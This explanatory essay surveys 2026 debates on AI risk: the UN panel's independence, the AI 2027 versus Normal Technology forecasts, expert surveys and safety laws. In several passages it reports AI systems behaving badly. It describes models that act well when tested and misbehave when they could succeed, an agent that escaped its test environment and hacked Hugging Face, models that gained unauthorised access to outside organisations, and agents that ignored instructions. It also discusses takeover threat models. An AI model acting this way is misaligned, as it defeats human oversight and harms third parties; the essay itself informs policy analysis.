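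When reporters asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before release, Bengio replied that recommendations would make the panel's work very politicised and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that leaving them out made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". The panel did not follow this rule strictly. It writes that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and calls a platform based at the United Nations "one promising option" for talks between governments, scientists and AI developers. The second suggestion is awkward for an independent panel because its own secretariat is at the United Nations.

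### The dispute over independence

A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, published a critique titled *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They object first to how the panel handles dissent. They write that its mandate is to document disagreement, yet it presents a consensus that smooths over differences. The panel has not published a threshold for that consensus or explained how it treats minority views. By contrast, the organisers of the 2017 Asilomar meeting announced that a principle needed 90 per cent support.

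The passage on loss of control supports this criticism. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to present competing views with the basis for each, as it already does in the economics section, and to state its confidence in calibrated language. For loss of control, the panel could give one confidence rating to the evidence that models misbehave in laboratories and another, probably much lower, to the evidence about what would happen outside them.

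They also find it unclear why the panel emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk but covers the inequalities and everyday harms of existing systems more thinly, and they note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of its best-known members. The complaint about thin coverage seems overstated, since the panel devotes whole sections to human rights, children, disinformation and the many languages that AI serves badly, and catastrophic outcomes take up little of the text. Their stronger and more basic point is that the panel doesn't explain how it chose or ranked its subjects, so nobody can check whether the ranking reflects the evidence or the membership.

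Another objection is that the panel relies on evidence from AI companies or groups close to them, even though it warns that these companies largely design the tests of their own models. Its account of Anthropic's Mythos model, for instance, draws heavily on Anthropic's own reports. Some of the evidence comes from outside the AI companies. After Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began using advanced models to look for security bugs, it fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The panel could have said which of its claims have support from outside the companies.

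Tucker and colleagues also worry that the panel undervalues existing laws by calling current governance inadequate, and that this could push governments to improvise recklessly. As an example of such improvisation, they cite a US export-control directive in June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. The directive came before the report, so it was not an effect of the panel's work.

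The sharpest part of the dispute is about conflicts of interest. The panel names its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry. It has not published the amounts, any conditions attached to them, or declarations of its members' interests. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of capture and that they do not doubt the members' integrity. They want individual declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, rules on when members must step aside, and pooled funding.

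Before the critique appeared, the UN had said that members serve in a personal capacity and are independent of any government, company or institution. Each member has promised not to accept instructions about the work from any government or other source, and must follow UN regulations on conduct. The panel also says that it had full discretion over the content, which partly addresses the critics' worry about pressure from governments. It adds that the staff who help draft its reports answer to the panel on matters of substance.

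These rules guard against outside instructions better than they guard against conflicts of interest. A researcher at an AI company can act without instructions from anyone and still own shares that would lose value if governments restricted frontier models. Other scientific bodies address such conflicts directly. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, and the climate panel has a committee that reviews its experts' declarations in confidence. Either system would give outsiders more information than the UN panel's assurances do. Tucker and colleagues prefer publishing the declarations. Their article discloses that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and that the outlet publishing the article has received money from the Omidyar Network.

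The critics also want a firewall between the panel and its secretariat. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy mandate, coordinates the secretariat. According to Oweke, governments had been unwilling to give the office that role and wanted to draw on a wider group of UN agencies, partly because those agencies compete for money and responsibilities. Staff from several of them did help with the report.

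The UN panel and the Safety Report are not fully independent of each other either. At least five of the panel's 40 members, including Bengio, have worked on the Safety Report as chair, writers or advisers. The panel cites the 2026 edition for several of its claims, including the evidence dilemma and the warning that safety assurances largely depend on developers' goodwill. A warning that appears in both reports may therefore reflect only one group's judgement.

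## Published debates between researchers who disagree

Researchers who debate in public under their own names can each make a full case, answer the other side and stop without agreeing. Members of an assessment panel, by contrast, have to settle on one text, so many of their disagreements never reach the reader. If a public exchange goes well, readers learn which step of the argument the two sides dispute.

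Two texts from April 2025 set off an unusually full debate. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon build superintelligence. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute and compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually. Seven months later, people from both sides wrote a joint statement, and events in 2026 have already tested parts of that statement. People within AI safety had already disagreed about how quickly AI would bring change.

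### The 2021 dialogues

In the autumn of 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in writing with two other safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano. The institute published the chat logs. All three thought that advanced AI could destroy humanity, so their debate could start with how hard that would be to prevent.

Ngo thought AI systems could do a lot of useful science, including research on their own safety, before they became able and inclined to take power. Yudkowsky replied that a system solves very hard problems by searching for plans that work, and that the same search would turn up plans for getting around its supervisors.

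Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about speed. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy visibly before any system could take over. In 2018 he had proposed a test of this view, which was whether the world economy would double within four years before it ever doubled within one. Yudkowsky thought AI's economic effects might stay modest until shortly before a takeover. They spent much of their time looking for near-term predictions on which they disagreed, and found few.

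Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one question on which their forecasts differed, about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by the end of 2025 below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had thought this result about twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who had trusted both equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one on such questions. The result is much weaker evidence about whether AI will take over without warning.

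In 2022, Christiano published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. He agreed that AI might deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, and that it could go from having large effects on the world to changing it unrecognisably in years, possibly months. One of the first disagreements he listed was over whether people could learn from failures along the way.

### Will there be time to learn from failures?

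Yudkowsky argues that people have to get safety right on the first critical try, since nobody can try again after a system has defeated humanity. Christiano accepts this but thinks researchers can learn a great deal beforehand from weaker systems that cheat, deceive or disobey.

Whether developers can keep up depends partly on how fast they repair faults. Suppose they need six months to notice a new kind of misbehaviour, trace its cause and change their training methods. If a new generation of models arrives every year, they can apply the lessons of each generation to the next. If automated research makes progress ten times as fast, a generation arrives about every five weeks, and five appear before the repair is ready. The steps between generations are no bigger than before, but people no longer have time to learn from them. If AI also speeds up repairs tenfold, they take less than three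 weeks and developers can keep up again, though legislators and outside auditors probably can't.

The early failures must also resemble the later ones. Developers can learn what to fix from a model that cheats clumsily on a programming test, but they have no failures to study if a model recognises tests and behaves well until misbehaviour would succeed.

Warning signs help only if people act on them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have named signs that should cause panic, such as AI agents escaping containment and hacking websites, or AI solving a Millennium Prize problem. These things have now happened, and Aaronson complains that many people just name a new sign to wait for. Christiano's hope that failures would come early enough to study now looks more plausible than the hope that society would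 respond to them.

In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano now gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that pressing ahead as fast as possible has a 50 per cent chance of ending disastrously. These estimates are consistent with his side of the 2021 argument with Yudkowsky, since progress can be both gradual and fast, as Christiano's own list had allowed. He still hopes that AI systems will work out much of the solution during the acceleration.

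### Two stories about what limits AI

*AI 2027* places the decisive events inside AI companies. In its scenario, models first take over the programming, then all of the research, and progress speeds up sharply in a loop called recursive self-improvement. It argues that companies do not know how to align the resulting systems with human values, and predicts that other means of control will fail as the systems become more capable than their supervisors.

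Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits lie outside the laboratory. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they describe a long causal chain between a new capability and its effects on society. A company has to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Better models do not remove these obstacles. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor also think harm comes mostly from how AI is used, which gives people many points at which to intervene. They think people can control AI without solving alignment, and that controlling it doesn't look particularly hard.

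The two sides at first disagreed about whether recursive self-improvement was central to their dispute. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, thought it was. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he predicts that it will begin within two to ten years and make any list of things AI can't do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it, because they think a system cannot overcome external limits by improving its own design.

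They also talked past each other about forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and similar events. Alexander answered that there was no reason to expect evolution to have made humans perfect forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor count what people can do with their tools, including AI, as human ability, and they think trained teams already get nearly as much out of the available data as anyone could. They chose not to answer Alexander point by point and wrote that moderated conversations had worked better.

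In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) divides the view behind *AI 2027* into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research and speed it up, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two, which is roughly the position Narayanan has been moving toward.

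### The joint statement of November 2025

In July 2025, participants in a two-day workshop at CSET looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future but found none, much as Yudkowsky and Christiano had struggled to find things to bet on. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, then drafted a statement from conversations with both sides, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in the magazine Asterisk, sets out eleven points of agreement.

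Much of the text depends on the term "strong AGI", which means systems that learn, adapt and act on their own at least as well as top humans, and that can do almost everything people can, but faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What both sides accept | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI may beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much this says about replacing people at work |
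| Strong AGI | It will probably not arrive before 2029 | Whether companies can build it in the laboratory or need long experience in the real world |
| Safety | Alignment is unsolved, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls would hold against strong AGI |
| Automated AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether it would cause an explosion of capabilities or stall for lack of real-world data |
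| Economic effects | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far bigger will soon follow |

They also agreed that current AI should not control critical systems, that independent auditors should examine frontier models, and that governments need more technical expertise.

Conditional wording made some of this agreement easier. Both sides accept that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI, and that it would not be one if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. Kokotajlo's side can accept the first claim because it expects the normal period to be short. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect strong AGI within a decade, so they can accept the second, but they say that its arrival by then would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful.

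The statement includes no equally clear event that would refute *AI 2027*, but one follows from the scenario's logic. If companies automate nearly all of their research and progress barely speeds up, the scenario's main mechanism is wrong. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they were still working on metrics to tell the two futures apart.

### What happened to the predictions in 2026

The shared prediction about benchmarks soon looked likely to come true. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released ten weeks earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours because the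 model could do nearly all of the test's tasks, so the benchmark was also becoming less useful for settling the argument.

Another prediction that the two sides shared was wrong, at least for mathematics. Kapoor and colleagues expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In September 2026, an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, although people had posed it.

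The authors of *AI 2027* have moved their dates in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| August 2026 | A company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI | 2027 | 2027 |

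The rows do not form a single trend because the milestones differ, and the last two are easier to reach than strong AGI. The last two forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the date for automated coding earlier, mainly because programming agents had improved faster than expected. But progress was still slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. By August, it was at 70 to 90 per cent, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

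A METR report on Anthropic then changed their forecasts abruptly. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

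Lifland and colleagues now give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This leaves little of their earlier agreement with Narayanan and Kapoor that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

The new forecasts depend heavily on an estimate that outsiders cannot fully check. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, and that the company was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic said it was concerned that the details could help competitors. This secrecy makes it harder to settle the dispute between the two sides of the joint statement, both of which had warned against rapid progress in secret.

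Narayanan has kept the framework but has stated its limits more clearly. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, but conceded that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. Narayanan (2026), in a July conference talk titled *What will be left for us to work on?*, called the framework correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement.

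In September, before METR's report, Narayanan argued that automating tasks need not speed up progress, let alone cause an intelligence explosion. AI writes almost all the code at many software companies, but these companies still need engineers, and it is unclear how much their customers have gained. Narayanan also thought that a fully autonomous loop could make people lose control of AI, and would be a better target for regulation than computing power. The two sides have moved closer on that point, although Narayanan still expects external bottlenecks between such a loop and superintelligence.

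Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues have also built a test, which *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes. An AI agent receives the central question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade its work. In the two case studies, the agents ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Narayanan accepts that such weaknesses might soon disappear and does not base the larger argument on them.

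### Patel changes sides, and hosts a debate

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revised an earlier view more than either camp did. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, doubted that human-like AI was close, because companies were still training models in separate skills such as using Excel. Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

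Mathematics was a major reason, because in two years AI went from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI proves theorems but has shown little ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel answers that AI research needs those abilities less than mathematics does. Companies want training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why, so a system that persistently tries combinations of known ideas could achieve a lot.

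The analogy is weakest where results are hard to check. A computer can verify a proof, but a method that improves a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out takes time and expensive hardware. Patel also cites figures from the same Anthropic post that Narayanan was discussing, which show the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rising from under 1 per cent in February to more than 26 per cent in August. Patel sees this as evidence of acceleration, while Narayanan thinks it shows only that people are delegating tasks.

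Patel's change of view is not independent support for *AI 2027*, because Patel relies on the same METR report and worked on parts of the essay with Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied to an objection from a reader who uses AI at work and agreed that models' poor ability to learn still limits their usefulness.

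On 27 November 2026, Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) had expected a debate but found they agreed on a lot. Their main dispute was about a "software-only singularity", in which AI makes research so much more efficient that progress explodes without more computer chips or real-world data. Erdil gave it a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50 per cent.

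Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and a colleague had expected AGI to take another three decades, so Erdil's expectations seem to have moved too, although "full automation" and "AGI" may not mean quite the same thing. Both debaters thought that even the lower probability was high enough to require a serious plan, and that antagonising China would make a treaty harder to reach. Erdil still thought it was too early to pause. They also disagreed about how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice.

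Some of their predictions for 2027 are easy to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on the large online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### What a list, a joint text and a conversation preserve

Christiano could state each disagreement without softening it because nobody else had to approve his list. But he gave few arguments for most of the points, and Yudkowsky had no say in how the list described his views.

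Each side had to accept the wording of the joint statement, so neither has probably caricatured the other. But some revealing differences are in the footnotes. One footnote says that the *AI 2027* side might eventually hand important decisions to AI systems, after rigorous proof that the systems were safe. A reader who saw only the heading, which says that AI must not make important decisions, would miss this.

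In a live conversation, people can correct a misreading at once. When Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo replied that the actual claim was that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI without a substantial slowdown. But spoken estimates are easily garbled. Erdil gave an estimate of "10-20%" over three years, which Patel summarised in writing as around 20 per cent before 2029. That is the top of Erdil's range, applied to a period almost a year shorter.

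### Who is missing

No procedure determines who takes part in these debates, and some people appear in more than one. Kokotajlo also debated Narayanan on the Limitless Podcast. In 2011, the trading firm Jane Street hosted a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about an intelligence explosion. The firm announced a new panel for October 2026 in a sponsor's message in *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), and the four panelists included Kokotajlo and Erdil.

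Researchers debating on forums and podcasts can respond to new evidence within days, but their debates are hard for officials to use, because following them means listening to hours of recordings and learning several sets of jargon. Unlike the climate panel's authors, the participants don't have to answer objections or record what changed. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND paper (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tries to turn the polarised argument into strategies that policymakers could develop, which is a different task from finding out who is right about the speed of AI research.

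AI ethics researchers play little part in these exchanges. None of the eleven agreements in the joint statement covers discrimination, workplace surveillance or the people whom existing systems have harmed, although Narayanan and Kapoor write about present harms elsewhere. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that talk of autonomous, superintelligent entities misdirects public concern and distorts regulation, and that safety worries "completely hijacked" policy discussion in September 2026. This objection to the framing doesn't settle whether AI is speeding up its own development. An ethics researcher could accept METR's estimate and still ask why that subject should come before the harms of systems already in use.

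## The safeguards experts rate highly and the laws governments passed

*AI 2027* and its critics disagree about how fast AI will advance, but both support having independent auditors examine frontier models. If experts agree more about safeguards than about the size of the risk, governments could adopt those safeguards without settling the argument over probabilities. Surveys find broad support for several measures, and some are now law in the European Union and California, though often in a narrower form than the one experts rated.

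### What 76 experts rated

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) reports a survey of experts on 27 measures that developers of the largest general-purpose models could take. Of the 303 people invited, 76 completed the survey. They specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons and other threats to public health, and harmful bias.

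Agreement was highest for reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, at 70 to 91 per cent depending on the risk. It was 70 to 86 per cent for risk assessments before release and 62 to 87 per cent for outside audits before release. Support varied more for red lines set by a third party, which would force a company to halt development or release, ranging from 51 to 78 per cent. Almost two thirds of the experts included outside audits among the ten measures they would combine.

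These figures describe how well the measures would work under ideal conditions. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that each measure was legally required, well run and overseen by a competent regulator, and did not ask them to weigh the costs. The team warns that a high rating does not necessarily mean an expert wants the measure adopted. Most people would agree that a speed limit of 20 kilometres an hour on every road would reduce deaths, but few would vote for it. The top-ten question comes closer to measuring priorities, but the experts could pick ten of the 27 measures without weighing costs, so they did not have to give up much.

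The team's criteria for choosing measures also made high ratings likely, because they included a plausible link to lower risk and past recommendations by experts. Few respondents would have to carry the measures out, since only 7.9 per cent worked in industry, compared with 17.2 per cent of those invited. Three of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in AI development the year before.

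### Do experts agree more about measures than about risks?

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked the same people both kinds of question in *AI and the Future of National Security*. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, invited 350 people through its professional networks, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Eighty-seven per cent of respondents worked or had worked for the US government. The Future of Life Institute supported this survey too.

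Respondents rated how well various approaches would reduce catastrophic risks, and 74 per cent gave testing and evaluation a four or five out of five (elsewhere in the report the figure is 79 per cent). They disagreed much more about the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 15 to 75 per cent.

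The two questions used different scales, so these results may not show that experts agree more about safeguards than about probabilities. Respondents could give any probability from 0 to 100 per cent but had only five ratings for a safeguard, and the 74 per cent figure combines two of them. The probabilities also look like a consensus when they are grouped in a similar way. For example, 87 per cent of respondents put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 10 per cent or more, which is a larger share than agreed about any of the safeguards.

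The wording matters too, because AI could operate outside human control without killing anyone. Only 26 per cent of respondents thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050. The Institute for Security and Technology recorded Tkeshelashvili saying at the survey's launch that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But the median estimate was 33 per cent, so at least half of them thought it less likely than not.

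Agreement about safeguards also weakens as the questions get more specific. Of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity section, 93 per cent wanted some regulatory standard for AI-related cyber risks. But 36 per cent preferred a federal minimum combined with rules for each sector, 31 per cent preferred sector rules alone, and 26 per cent wanted mandatory federal rules across all sectors. In the full survey, 38 per cent favoured a balance between speed and safety in AI development, 32 per cent leaned towards safety and 29 per cent towards speed. Two officials who both rate testing highly may therefore disagree about whether to delay a model by six months to finish the tests.

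### How many developers would a law have to reach?

Regulators can supervise three companies more easily than dozens of developers in many countries. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another American think tank, asked foreign policy experts which of these situations they expected. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. CFR recruited respondents by emailing its members and a network of partner institutes abroad, and 84 per cent of those who gave their location were based in North America.

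The questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked, "By 2035, how concentrated or diffused do you expect frontier AI capabilities to be?" Respondents answered on a slider from "2-3 actors" to "dozens". Forty-six per cent expected concentration and 54 per cent expected diffusion, with only 10 per cent of all respondents near the middle. Brandt and Segal describe the 54 per cent as expecting dozens of developers, but someone who put the slider at 65 may have had ten in mind.

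Age accounts for part of the split. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61 per cent expected concentration, compared with 32 per cent of those aged 65 or over. The older group made up 41 per cent of those who gave their age, so a younger panel might have reversed the headline result. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that the two sides disagree about how the technology will develop. One side expects better models to keep requiring more data and computing power, which few can afford, while the other expects breakthroughs that make frontier models cheap.

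How well existing laws work will depend partly on whether a few rich companies stay ahead in building the most dangerous models. California's heaviest duties, for example, fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they would not cover an equally capable model that a small laboratory built cheaply.

The respondents agreed more about governance, and over 80 per cent expected it to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035. CFR also asked how various events would affect governance if they happened within three years, and more than 70 per cent thought a serious accident would make it more coherent. The takeaways article calls an accident "the most likely trigger for change", but CFR did not ask how likely an accident was.

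### Three safeguards under three sets of rules

Governments soon faced a milder version of such an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Officials in different jurisdictions could demand different things from the companies.

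The European Union's voluntary code of practice describes one way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. California passed SB 53 in 2025. The table compares these rules with US federal policy.

| | Incident reporting | Outside audits before release | Risk assessments | Enforcement in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among Uuk and colleagues' experts | 70–91% | 62–87% | 70–86% | Experts assumed a competent regulator |
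| European Union | Legal duty; code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days | In the code, with exceptions | Legal duty; under the code, a full report to the regulator and a public summary where necessary | Information requests to two companies; fines of up to 3% of yearly sales |
| California | Legal duty; 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No duty, but companies disclose what outside evaluators did | Legal duty to publish a summary | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
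| US federal government | No general duty | No general duty | No general duty | Mostly voluntary cooperation |

Experts, companies and officials were drawing on much the same ideas. The EU adopted the AI Act before Uuk and colleagues ran their survey, so the overlap between the law and the expert ratings doesn't show that legislators followed the experts. The team also points out that the top-rated measures resembled promises that leading companies had made to the White House in 2023.

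### Reporting incidents

The experts in the 2024 survey rated a broad form of incident reporting that includes near misses. Many compared it with reporting in aviation, though one warned that too many reports could overwhelm the people reading them.

California's reporting duty is narrower. Losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A break-in at a software company rarely injures anyone. The law did not cover the OpenAI hack, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls that a mistake. Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests, according to the bill text published by the law firm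 Sidley. This may make companies more candid, but it also stops outside researchers from learning from the failures.

In Europe, the main obstacle is jurisdiction. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, says the Office judged the documents that the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient, and asked both about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that some lawyers think an exemption for research puts such tests beyond the Act's reach. If they are right, the law is weakest during research, when developers know least about a new model.

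Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open as early as December. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of yearly sales, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. California would have to prove 600 separate violations to fine a company that much.

Federal officials had no general reporting duty to rely on. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the public accounts of that summer's incidents varied greatly in detail and rigour, which a standard reporting form could have prevented.

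### Auditing models before release

Supporters of outside audits argue that a company wanting to release a model has a reason to judge it safe. But some experts in the 2024 survey pointed out that auditors had no standard methods, would be hard to keep independent, and might miss harms that build up slowly.

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it focused on the largest models without enough evidence about where the danger lay. He asked a group of experts for advice, and they suggested independent outside evaluation of advanced models, according to CalMatters. But the later law, SB 53, only makes companies disclose the role of any outside evaluators they use, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell,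 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

Companies that sign the EU code promise to have independent evaluators assess their models. They can skip this if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none, or if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the AI Act requires.

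A shortage of auditors is a practical reason to delay making audits compulsory, since an auditor who is rushed or not independent could give false reassurance. California is now trying to address that shortage. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes two new state laws. One covers organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and the other creates a register of auditors and sets standards for their independence. In November 2026, after consulting four outside experts, the state government recommended compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also wants wider incident reporting and the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The legislature has not yet passed these proposals.

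### Publishing risk assessments

Uuk and colleagues asked experts to rate the value of assessing risks before release, but not whether companies should publish the results. The ratings are therefore little evidence of support for the part of SB 53 that matters most to the public, which requires large developers to publish a summary of their assessment with each new frontier model. Every three months, developers must also send the state an assessment of the risks from using their models internally, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. These internal assessments are confidential, and companies can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

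*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this approach as a response to the evidence dilemma described in the International AI Safety Report. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Governments can check the companies' claims and write better rules later. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure when nobody knows which detailed rules would work.

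It depends, however, on whether officials can notice what a company has left out. Many of IST's respondents doubted that the federal government could do this in national security. They described agencies that lack technical staff, cannot test systems on their own and rely on what vendors tell them. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California also needs a stronger evaluation system and fuller information about serious incidents.

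### Why Washington has done less

The federal government requires less of developers than it did in 2024, because President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on safety tests in January 2025. Trump's own AI orders prioritize removing barriers to adoption over adding restrictions, according to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. The Delphi panel rated both developers and governments as highly responsible for reducing AI risks, but this approach leaves most of that work to developers.

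One reason is competition with China. If American companies stop to complete an audit and Chinese companies do not, the United States could lose its lead. The Defense Department wrote in its January 2026 strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". One of IST's respondents thought that leaders' focus on risk "limits our ability to innovate", while others would move resources into arms control even if that somewhat reduced American capabilities. Competition is a stronger argument against long delays than against incident reports, which take little time and need not reveal how a company builds its models.

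Newsom accuses Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". Supporters of a single national law reply that companies cannot easily follow different rules in every state. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress, would create a federal framework and override state laws on model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Its sponsors have not formally introduced it, and Congress has not adopted separate proposals to limit the pace of frontier development. If passed as written, the draft could block some of the independent testing that California wants to require.

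## Open letters and the 2026 campaign to slow frontier AI

In 2026, many of the calls to limit the pace of frontier development came from people inside the leading AI companies, who made their case mostly in open letters and essays. An open letter is the simplest way to show agreement because it requires only a text and signatures, not a survey, panel or workshop.

### What signatures can show

A long list of names shows that many people will publicly support a statement, but not what share of their profession agrees with them. If 1,000 out of 20,000 researchers sign a letter, the other 19,000 may oppose it, be indifferent or never have seen it. Surveys miss people too, but their respondents include some who disagree, whereas a letter lists only supporters. Someone with doubts about one clause also has to accept it or not sign.

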